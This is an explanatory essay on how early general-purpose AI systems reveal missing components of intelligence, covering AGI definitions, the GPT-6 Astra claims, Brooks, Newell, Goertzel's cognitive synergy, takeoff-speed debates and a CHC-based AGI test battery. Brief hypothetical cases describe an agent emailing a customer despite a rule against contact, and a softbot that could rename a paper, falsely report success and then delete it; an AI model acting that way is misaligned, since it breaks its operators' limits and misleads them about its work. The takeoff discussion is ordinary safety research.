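# What remains unsolved once early general-purpose AI systems work, and how such systems reveal it

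## The claim, and what counts as an early general system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. The term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess unless people substantially reprogrammed it. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) sets the contrasting goal of machines with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans".

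Researchers have not agreed on a list of what a general-purpose AI system needs, and some doubt that anyone can write one in advance. They expect people to find the remaining problems by building general systems that only partly work, using them, and studying where they fail. The weak form of this claim is that early general systems show which problems remain, and the strong form adds that they also help solve them, for instance by running experiments on their own successors. The arguments for it predate today's systems, and some of the best known come from the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel.

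The weak form has precedents in earlier work. Adams and his co-authors borrowed a list of requirements for AGI from Laird and Wray and warned that it was "sure to evolve". They also quoted Laird and Wray's opinion that building agents and trying them on real tasks is among the best ways to improve the list. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, hoped progress would be slow enough for researchers to use the data from each stage to revise their concepts and designs. But Goertzel also thought partial progress was hard to evaluate. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, traced the difficulty to "cognitive synergy", the hypothesis that the parts of a mind achieve little until they work together.

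A working system may also show that an expected gap is absent. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on puzzles people can solve, had guessed that machines would continue to need many more moves than people to master an unfamiliar game. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September 2026, used fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level.

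The strong form of the claim requires more. Goertzel and Pitt remarked that resolving the questions around developing AGI safely may take an intelligence beyond the human level, but such a machine would hardly be an early one. A closer case is OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI credits the proof to an unreleased internal model and says it then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Outside mathematicians still have to scrutinise the result. Even if it holds, it is a theorem about fluids, whereas the strong form concerns a missing part of intelligence.

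### What would be missing, and from what

A component is an ability or mechanism, such as long-term memory, that people say general intelligence requires. The 2012 list includes handling new tasks without reprogramming, knowledge about one's own thinking, and learning gradually while in use. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) includes learning from limited data, gaining new knowledge without destroying the old, knowing what one does not know, and working out what somebody wants from vague instructions. Gradual learning and self-knowledge appear on both lists. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also score the components, which they take from a psychological theory of human abilities, and give each a weight of 10%. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, so a total on their scale partly reflects that choice.

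Which components count as missing depends on what AGI means, and the definitions in use pull in different directions:

- OpenAI's charter speaks of highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- ARC Prize asks for the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
- Google DeepMind researchers proposed a ladder of levels in 2023, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", based on what a system does and not on how it does it. They did not fix which tasks to use.

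Suppose a machine did most paid work well but needed ten thousand times as much practice as a person to learn each job. It would satisfy OpenAI's charter but fail ARC Prize's definition, which would treat its slow learning as a missing component rather than just an expense. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, machine learning engineer Arseny Moskvichev concludes that the goal is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap to it and no reliable way to recognise it.

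Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but their minds change so quickly that they are poor long-term planners. She expects similar limits in machines. If she is right, nobody will ever complete the list of components, because adding one may weaken another. Her argument does less damage to the weak form of the claim than it first appears to, because an engineer can still find out what a particular system fails to do, and which fixes make something else worse, without believing that the abilities form a single general intelligence.

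### From OpenCog to language models

Goertzel used the word "proto-AGI" for steps toward human-level intelligence. He had in mind his own open-source project, OpenCog, which was to combine explicit logical knowledge with a part that worked more like a neural network. Goertzel and Pitt described proto-AGI systems as "dramatic partial progress toward human-level AGI", but admitted that it would be hard to write a rigorous test to distinguish them from narrow AI. Goertzel and Yu (2014), in *From here to AGI*, laid out a route through proto-AGI applications in six areas: videogame characters, mobile robots, genomics, dialogue, theorem proving and program learning. They thought the route might take a decade or less, but conceded that the existing designs were only partly built and poorly tested. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) still called OpenCog's successor an "in-progress software system".

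Meanwhile, other people built large language models, which fit the term "proto-AGI" better. Developers train these models chiefly on text, and a single model can now handle dialogue, programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games. The models meet the first requirement on the 2012 list almost trivially, since a user can set a new task in plain words. They do much worse on the last requirement, gradual learning while in use, because of how developers make them. A proto-AGI in this sense is a working system that handles many kinds of task but still lacks something its builders or critics think general intelligence needs.

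### How developers make and run a current system

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two main stages.

The first is pretraining. Developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of one). If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 6.9 when *p* is one in a thousand. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more text. Predicting the next token well across textbooks, court rulings and computer code requires a good deal of knowledge about all of them, which the weights come to hold.

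In reinforcement learning, the second stage, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, and an automatic checker, a person or another model scores the result. The training program then changes the weights to make the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, attributes the model to years of work on both stages and on alignment, the effort to make a model act as people intend.

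After training, the weights normally stay fixed. If a user corrects the model on Monday, the correction is lost by Tuesday unless other software has stored it. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training without losing what was there before. Changing the weights for a new task tends to damage performance on old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, so simply continuing to train the model does not provide this ability.

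Besides its weights, the model has a context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. It can follow a new rule as long as the rule is in the window. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, stores notes and decides what it sees at each step. An agent is a model in a harness that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Long jobs overfill the window, so many harnesses use "compaction", replacing earlier work with a summary. Arbisoft's *Are We Really Entering the AGI Era With GPT-6 Astra?*, a software firm's blog post, points out that the summary can drop a detail that matters later, such as why the first attempt at a repair failed.

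### One failure, three suspects

A company might ask an agent to clean up its customer records, with instructions that begin with a rule against contacting any customer. Several hundred steps later, the agent might find two addresses for the same woman and email her to ask which is correct.

Three different failures could have led to the same email to the customer. Memory may have failed, with compaction cutting the rule out of the context window. The rule may still have been there but the reasoning failed, because the model never connected "send a query" with "contact a customer". Or the model may have misjudged what its employer wanted, and taken the rule as a ban on sales messages that still allowed a polite question.

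An investigator could check what the context window held at that step, restore the rule and rerun the step, or reword the rule. If restoring the rule fixes the fault, memory is the likely cause. Even then, an engineer might attribute the fault to a bad summary produced by the harness, while a researcher might attribute it to the fixed weights, which left the model nowhere else to store the rule. Failures in working systems are therefore informative mostly when someone can vary one thing at a time.

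In one real case, Astra's best score on ARC Prize's game test was 62.7% with a plain harness, in which the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing context. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model could not work out unfamiliar games. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the plain harness, so on its view the gap still matters.

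### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to around this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. In a separate interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

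Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, followed on 6 September with a post on X saying that "AGI has arrived". Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reported that the post also credited Nvidia's hardware, on which OpenAI had trained the model. It was his second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that he cited the popularity of AI agents the first time. Both men had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. That is a reason for caution, though it does not make them wrong. Neither said what he meant by AGI, which is a bigger problem.

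Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but accused the critics of moving the goalposts. That complaint has some force, because Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but now pointed instead to ten demanding tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. A critic who has signed one definition ought to say how Astra does on it before using another. OpenAI was inconsistent too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

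The most systematic reply came on 10 September from the AGI Society, which has its own AGI conference and journal. It noted that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in typed conversation, to Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

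Astra had never taken some of these tests. For the imitation game, and for the Lovelace Test, which asks for a creation that the machine's designers cannot explain through its design, the AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes one imitation game trial, in which people held five-minute conversations with GPT-4.5 and with another person, then guessed which was human. Astra's evaluations covered areas such as reasoning, computer use, software engineering and science, none of which involves a robot body, so they can't show whether it would pass the coffee test. The AGI Society also cautioned against combining the achievements of different models. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a different system, if it is correct at all.

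The results that did exist for Astra were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, but these are consistent with what researchers call a jagged profile, meaning high ability in some areas and low ability in others that people find no harder. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, but he gave no example. Whether Astra counts as AGI makes little difference to the search for such failures, because the label does not change them.

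Brockman had announced that ARC Prize's test was "saturated", meaning that scores were now too high to distinguish between systems. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a step towards generalisation, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them often lacks. ARC Prize is now working out how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

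## Arguments for and against learning from incomplete systems

### The flight researchers of the 1890s

Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and by the mid-1980s he thought most AI researchers were working on badly chosen pieces of the problem. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), which he wrote in 1987 but did not publish in a journal until four years later, explains his reasons with a story about the 1890s.

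In the story, a group of scientists who want to build a flying machine travel by time machine to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They return home convinced that artificial flight is possible and start copying what they saw. They do well with the tilted seats and double-paned windows. Having heard that Boeing employs thousands of people, they split into specialist groups, which rarely talk to each other. The seat group builds its frames from solid steel, reasoning that weight can't be a problem for such a big, heavy aeroplane. All the scientists give up aerodynamics because none of the passengers they questioned knew anything about it.

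The steel seat carries most of the argument. It would pass any test a seat maker could devise, and only an attempt to take off would show the fault. Brooks thought AI researchers were in the same position, with separate groups perfecting planners, vision programs and stores of knowledge that nobody had joined into a working whole. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows how to divide human-level intelligence into parts. In a passage quoted by Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks called it "too complex and little understood to be correctly decomposed into the right subpieces".
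2. Anyone who builds one part alone has to guess what the other parts will supply. A planning program might start from the statement that a person can sit or stand on a chair. The programmer has then already done the difficult work of deciding what matters about a chair, and the program only has to search through the possibilities.
3. A wrong guess stays hidden for a long time. In the AI of the day, as Brooks wrote in a 1990 article that Jordanous also quotes, a system did nothing at all until its builders had combined many of the modules.
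4. Researchers should therefore build complete systems from the start, beginning with very simple ones. They should let each one loose in the real world and add abilities only to a system that already works.

Brooks followed this plan by building his robots in layers. The bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things. The next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places, while the lower layers kept running. If a robot began bumping into desks after its builders added the third layer, they would suspect that layer first. In practice the robots were less tidy. Jordanous quotes a remark that the laboratory had no plans for them and that they were "patch upon patch upon kludge".

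He also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that sense and move well, and a comparatively short time to get from there to farming and writing. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can cope with its surroundings. This argument now looks weak, because language models acquired language and a good deal of mathematics without a body, so engineers don't have to follow the order in which evolution produced abilities. However, the four steps don't depend on this argument.

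Brooks's own programme modestly supports the idea that incomplete systems show what is missing. *New Approaches to Robotics* reported that robots of this kind had come to use representations, plans, goals and learning, some of which the early machines lacked. Much later, Brooks told The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* that after 20 years his field had become "pretty good at navigation", but that no robot handled objects or really understood the ones it encountered outside the laboratory. His new targets were the hand skills of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. Two decades of building complete robots had identified a few specific gaps but had not closed them.

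### Newell's complaint about isolated findings

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had reached a similar conclusion about psychology more than a decade earlier. Commenting on the papers at a symposium, he thought them excellent but could not see how their findings would fit together. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1973), he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether people have one memory store or two. He doubted that another thirty years of this work, with a hundred more phenomena and forty more questions, would produce a science of the mind. Researchers had already studied one puzzle, about how people report words heard in both ears at once, for 18 years and written hundreds of papers on it.

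He blamed this partly on the fact that people can do the same task by different methods. One of the symposium's experiments timed people judging how many dots were in a small group, and each extra dot seemed to take 66 milliseconds. When the experimenter kept only one person's trials without eye movements, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. The first figure had come from a mixture of methods. Newell's rule was "Never average over methods", because the average may not match what anyone does.

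Researchers were also leaving out what he called the control structure, meaning whatever decides which mental step comes next. Knowing a programming language's operations (add, compare, store) isn't enough to work out what a program can do in a given time, because that depends on the order in which the program carries them out. Similarly, a psychologist who knows the mental operations but not the control structure can always invent another explanation for a result, so the argument is never settled.

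Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could write models complete enough to carry out the experimental task, study all of one complex task such as chess, or build a single program that did many small tasks, including reading the instructions for each. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he spent much of the rest of his career on the third option, developing a general problem-solving program called Soar until his death in 1992. John Laird, who built Soar with him, later co-wrote the list of requirements for AGI that Adams and his co-authors borrowed.

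The best illustration of the second remedy was a thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau wrote a program that simulated the whole process. It had half a dozen or more adjustable values, such as the time needed to move a number into memory. He measured each value in a separate small experiment instead of tuning them all until the program's timings matched people's. This made the complete model a real test, because he could not have hidden a wrong prediction by adjusting the values.

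Newell's argument supports Brooks on the need for complete, working systems. Newell even contrasted psychology with AI, where he saw new programs do everything their predecessors did "and more besides". But a psychologist can compare a complete model with people, step by step, and reject it when the timings differ. An AGI builder with a half-working system has no finished one to compare it with, and knows only whether it succeeded or failed.

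### Do the first systems have to be robots?

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but saw no reason to give the agents bodies. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), he argued that an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Software is cheaper to experiment with. Researchers who use it also avoid the difficulties of sensing and movement, which he thought were distracting Brooks and his colleagues from the central questions of AI.

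Etzioni, Lesh and Segal built Rodney, a "softbot", or software robot, that worked in UNIX by typing commands and reading the replies. According to their 1994 paper, *Building Softbots for UNIX*, it could watch a bulletin board for posts containing the word "bicycle", or compress every large file that nobody had changed for more than a week. They had given it descriptions of over forty UNIX commands, including each command's required conditions and effects.

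UNIX posed problems that the toy worlds of earlier planning programs had not. No agent could know the name of every file on every connected machine, and the softbot's stored information went out of date as other users changed things. The designers had to add a third truth value, "unknown", to true and false. They also had to distinguish between finding out whether something was true and making it true. If someone asked for the file named "core-dump", an ordinary planner might rename a research paper "core-dump" and report success. An instruction to delete the file would then destroy the paper. Etzioni wrote that work on the softbot had led his group to study planning with incomplete information and acting before a plan was finished. This is a small, clear case of a working software system, rather than a robot, changing which problems its builders studied.

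Most of today's agents work through files, browsers and command lines, so they resemble the softbot more than Brooks's robots. Etzioni has largely won the argument over the choice of test bed. But, as with the coffee test, such agents show nothing about work that needs a body.

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had a more damaging objection. Brooks held that the great majority of human activity needs no concepts, only well-tuned links between sensing and acting. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) gives the share in Brooks's claim as 97%. Kirsh used "concept" to mean, at a minimum, the ability to pick out something that several objects share and to consider that other objects might share it too. He agreed that people can do a surprising amount without concepts. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the player can see from the shapes whether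 a piece fits, and doesn't have to plan ahead because placing one piece correctly never stops another from fitting.

By contrast, a host making tea for guests has to work out how many cups to bring and whether they will stay on the tray all the way to the parlour, and can't tell either from what is visible near the teapot. Kirsh listed other activities of this kind, such as predicting what somebody else will do, preparing for dangers still out of sight, and following advice given from another person's point of view. He also doubted that one narrow skill would develop into the next. A robot that recognises drink cans by a streak of red cannot recognise a coffee cup the same way. Its builders can add a cup detector, then another for jugs, but eventually they'll need some description of shape that covers all three.

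Kirsh approved of building such robots to see how far they could go, but he objected to treating success with insect-like behaviour as evidence about human thought. His objection also implies a limit on learning from failures, since a system can only fail informatively at things it can attempt. If a robot has no way of taking advice, its builders could improve it for years without learning how advice-taking goes wrong. Language models are much better placed in this respect, because they attempt almost anything a user can describe.

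The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, called the wider mistake the "first-step fallacy", a name he credited to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher. It is the assumption that AI research moves along a continuous path to human-level intelligence, so that every improvement, however small, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus liked how his brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing higher does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but it doesn't lead to building a rocket.

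The fallacy mainly affects how we interpret successes, whereas the claim that early systems show what remains unsolved relies on failures. But failures can mislead too. The monkey's failures would have taught it about thin branches and wet bark, which are problems of climbing. Similarly, some failures of language models may be peculiar to them, and a future system built differently may never face the same problems. A gap that appears in several kinds of system is better evidence that general intelligence needs the missing part.

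### When parts are useless on their own

Dreyfus thought early success could mislead people. Goertzel and Wigmore worried in 2011 that a half-built AGI on exactly the right path might instead look like a failure. To illustrate cognitive synergy, they imagined that human-level AGI needs ten components, that a system with eight would be badly impaired, and that one with six or seven might do hardly anything. They added that nobody had seriously proposed a list of exactly ten, and that the real relationship between components and ability was surely looser.

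They then made a stronger assumption, "tricky cognitive synergy". They supposed that, for any single task, somebody could write a program that was simpler than six of the ten components and did the task much better than those six. One possible reason is that parts that must work together are harder to build. Goertzel's team had found this in OpenCog, where fitting a process closely to all the others took more work than preparing a similar one for use on its own. If the assumption holds, no test of partial progress can work, because a narrow program will beat the unfinished general system on every test, however close to completion that system is.

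An invented example shows how much a system's ability can depend on the way its components combine. The system has ten components, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully working). Eight score 1 and two score 0.1. If the system's ability is the average of the scores, it is (8 + 0.2) / 10, or 0.82. If it is the product, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, because multiplying by the eight perfect scores changes nothing. Engineers then repair the two weak components, one after the other.

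| State of the system | Ability as an average | Ability as a product |
|---|---|---|
| Two components at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| One repaired | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Both repaired | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a system's ability is the average of its components' scores, an observer can learn a lot from the unfinished system. Suppose eight of ten components score 1 and two score 0.1, for an average of 0.82. The system works well enough for people to use, repairing each weak component adds 0.09 in either order, and the average is a fair guide to how much remains to be fixed. But the average doesn't show where the weakness is, since ten components at 0.82 would produce the same figure.

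If ability is the product of the parts' success rates, the first system completes only one task in a hundred, even though eight of its ten parts are perfect. An outsider could not tell it from a hopeless design. After one repair it completes ten in a hundred, which is still poor, and after the second it completes them all. Most people would then credit the breakthrough to whichever part the engineers repaired last.

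The first repair adds 0.09 in both columns, so the size of that gain doesn't show which rule applies. An observer has to compare the gain with the starting level, or wait for the second repair, which adds 0.09 in one column and 0.90 in the other.

Neither column fits current language models well. They lack continual learning, so they would be close to useless if ability were a simple product with one factor near zero. A more plausible rule is that success on a task is the product of only the components that task needs. In the example, a task that needs neither weak component would always succeed, a task that needs one would succeed 10% of the time, and a task that needs both would succeed 1% of the time. That would produce a jagged profile, and it would make incomplete systems informative after all, since researchers could compare tasks that differ in a single requirement. Running a project,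 for example, requires remembering what happened last month, unlike translating a paragraph.

Current models are also evidence against the full form of tricky synergy, which implies that a special-purpose program should beat an unfinished general system at every task. A single language model now handles many kinds of task that used to need separate programs. Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that language models are not partial AGIs in their sense, but they didn't say how to recognise a partial AGI, which weakens their argument. They used it to advise AGI developers not to worry much about producing impressive results along the way, but a developer with a bad design could use the same argument to excuse decades of unimpressive results.

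Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, suggested a safeguard in the comments under their post. He would be convinced by a system that made coffee only if it could show a history of learning the skills leading up to coffee-making. Goertzel answered that a cheat could write the finished skill into the program and have it appear gradually. He and Wigmore wrote that they had proved nothing and would celebrate if somebody found a convincing measure of partial progress.

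### Could one part be all that is missing?

In the last row of the product column, one repair takes a system from 0.10 to 1.00. AI safety researchers have argued for years about a similar jump during "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to enormous ones. If only one essential part of AGI is missing, takeoff could be abrupt, and earlier systems would have given little warning.

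In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles within one year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that this AGI would still have almost as large an effect on the world. He considered the idea that one final insight might suddenly release a system's full power, but knew of no really good historical example. Important insights had mostly arrived long before anyone needed them, or in a weak form that people improved over many years.

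If ability is a product, the first ground still holds because the system at 0.10 comes before the system at 1.00, but the second then fails because a system that fails nine times in ten has much less effect than one that always succeeds. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on parts being useful before the set is complete, which Goertzel and Wigmore denied.

People who expect a sudden jump often point to our own species. Humans split from chimpanzees only a few million years ago and have similar brains, yet became vastly more capable, which suggests that some small addition made the difference. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers constantly work on usefulness and would find such an addition early, in a weak form. The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but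 he called the arguments speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A single evolutionary event probably can't settle the matter.

At about the same time, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the arguments for a jump in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). It measured the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Large jumps are extremely rare in other technologies, and none of the arguments convinced the group that one was more likely for AGI, though it left the question open.

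For the ten components, the result of this measure depends heavily on how the earlier trend is extended. Suppose engineers took nine years to raise ability from 0.01 to 0.10, and the final repair then raised it to 1.00. If the trend is a straight line, ability grew by 0.01 a year, and the final gain of 0.90 equals ninety years of progress. If ability instead multiplies by the same factor every year, the final gain equals only nine years of progress, because both gains are tenfold. AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgement to decide how to extend a trend, so two people could disagree about whether the same repair was unusual.

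Language models have so far fitted Christiano's picture fairly well, since people found them useful years before anyone seriously called one an AGI. This supports the case for learning from early systems, because useful systems get heavy use, which exposes their failures. A later jump is still possible, for instance if somebody solves continual learning and many other abilities turn out to depend on it.

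### Tracing a failure to its cause

Having many failures to study helps only if researchers can work out what caused them. Kirsh observed that the same behavioural failure can need different fixes. Someone repairing a radio tries the usual adjustments first and, if those don't help, has to reason about how the radio works. Kirsh doubted that a robot with no model of its surroundings could do the equivalent.

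The softbot had a simple version of this problem. Etzioni and colleagues wrote that when a command failed, the fault might lie in the softbot's description of the command or in its model of the world. The 1994 version went back and tried another plan without investigating the failure, so it could get past the failure without anyone learning the cause.

Suppose the softbot tries to count the words in a file and gets an error. Its record that it can read the file may be out of date because the owner has since withdrawn permission. Or the record may be right, and the designers left out a condition when they described the counting command. Checking the permission again, without changing anything else, would distinguish these cases. If the softbot still has permission, the description is probably wrong. The softbot could also rewrite both the record and the description at once and get its word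 count, but then nobody would know which had been wrong.

The difficulty is familiar to doctors and psychologists who assess brain injuries, as Tom Michael, who worked in that field, explained in a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's post. Some rare symptoms point to damage in one small area, but trouble with planning can come from damage to any of the many processes that planning uses. Tests measure this trouble reliably but often can't show which process has failed in a particular patient. Simpler tasks would help isolate the cause. In AI, however, a narrow program can solve simple tasks most easily, so good performance on them is weak evidence of general ability.

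Goertzel answered that machines are easier to examine than patients. Researchers can look inside an AI system, change something small and watch what happens. This makes repairing one part at a time the best available test of a suspected cause. Researchers replace the suspected part's output with the correct one, keep everything else the same and run the task again, several times if the results vary. For example, they could restore the missing rule to the agent that emailed a customer.

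The repair has to change only one thing, but it often changes several, as when a new harness alters both an agent's memory and its tools. Newell's rule about averages also applies, because an agent may solve a problem by careful deduction on one run and by a lucky guess on the next. A repair that helps the deduction may make the guess less likely to succeed, so the overall success rate could stay the same even though the deduction improved.

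A correct repair can also produce no visible improvement. If a system is only as good as its weakest part, the one in the example, which has two weak components, still scores 0.1 after engineers repair only one of them. They might test each repair separately and conclude that neither mattered. They would see an improvement only after repairing both, and ten components make 45 possible pairs. Dansereau's method helps shorten the search by measuring each part separately to find the weak ones before anyone combines repairs. That requires a list of the parts, which Brooks said nobody had.

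## Test batteries modelled on human cognitive abilities

Psychologists have divided human intelligence into a list of abilities. The most widely used list is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues turned it into a test for machines. They count a machine as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and their battery tests those abilities one by one.

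The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores rise and fall together. Suppose a thousand people take thirty tests. If the people who know many words also tend to know many historical facts, while scores for rotating shapes follow a separate pattern, the method puts the vocabulary and history tests in one group and the shape-rotation test in another. After a century of such studies, the theory has three levels. The top level is a single factor, general intelligence, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. The second level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, and the third contains more than 80 narrow ones, such as remembering unrelated pairs of things.

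One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and derived their ten from the rest. They excluded smell and touch, for example, but kept vision and hearing.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

The battery is a set of task descriptions, not a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Many tasks have a pass mark. To earn two points for arithmetic, for example, a model must score more than 95% on a well-known set of school word problems. The paper applies the battery to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

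| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Earn the top mark in school-leavers' exams in science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning | 0 | 7 |
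| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat pattern cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
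| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores are very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Ten of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in these tests.

Anyone who knew how the models worked could have predicted what looks like the most important finding, the two zeros for memory storage. The rules require a new session, so the context window no longer holds the limerick, and they forbid external tools. Since the weights are fixed, the model has nowhere left to store it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described current models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). The battery's smaller findings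 were more informative, because nobody could have predicted them from the fact that the weights are fixed. GPT-5 could do university calculus but failed the card-sorting task and scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes folding cubes and reading clocks.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using a strength to cover a weakness. The main example is putting a whole codebase or weeks of correspondence into a very long context window because the model can't store any of it permanently. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks. Searching the internet similarly makes up for unreliable recall. Both methods help users but make it harder to tell from finished work which ability is missing.

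### Hallucination as a fault of memory

A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. The battery counts this as a fault in retrieving long-term memories, and avoiding it is worth four of the ten points for retrieval. One question is what key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, which never took place. To get the four points, a model must answer SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, without searching the internet and hallucinate on fewer than 5% of them. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the AGI definition, and Laura Hiscott (2025) put GPT-5's rate at more than 30%. They noted that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, though still more than people.

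The four points mix two abilities, recalling facts and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and an engineer would probably fix failures in the two differently. Calling a wrong answer a memory fault suggests that the right fact is in the weights and the model fails to retrieve it. That may be true of a wrong birthday, but it can't be true of the South African campaign, because there is nothing to retrieve and the model needs to notice that it doesn't know of one. Khoja and Hiscott remark that a good score depends on recognising uncertainty. A model that declined every question would also meet the 5% limit as written, without retrieving anything.

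### Would 90% be nearly there?

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%, so a system with full marks in nine and zero in the tenth scores 90%. If the missing ability is long-term storage, the system would forget every colleague and correction at the end of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case, call it "amnesia" and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

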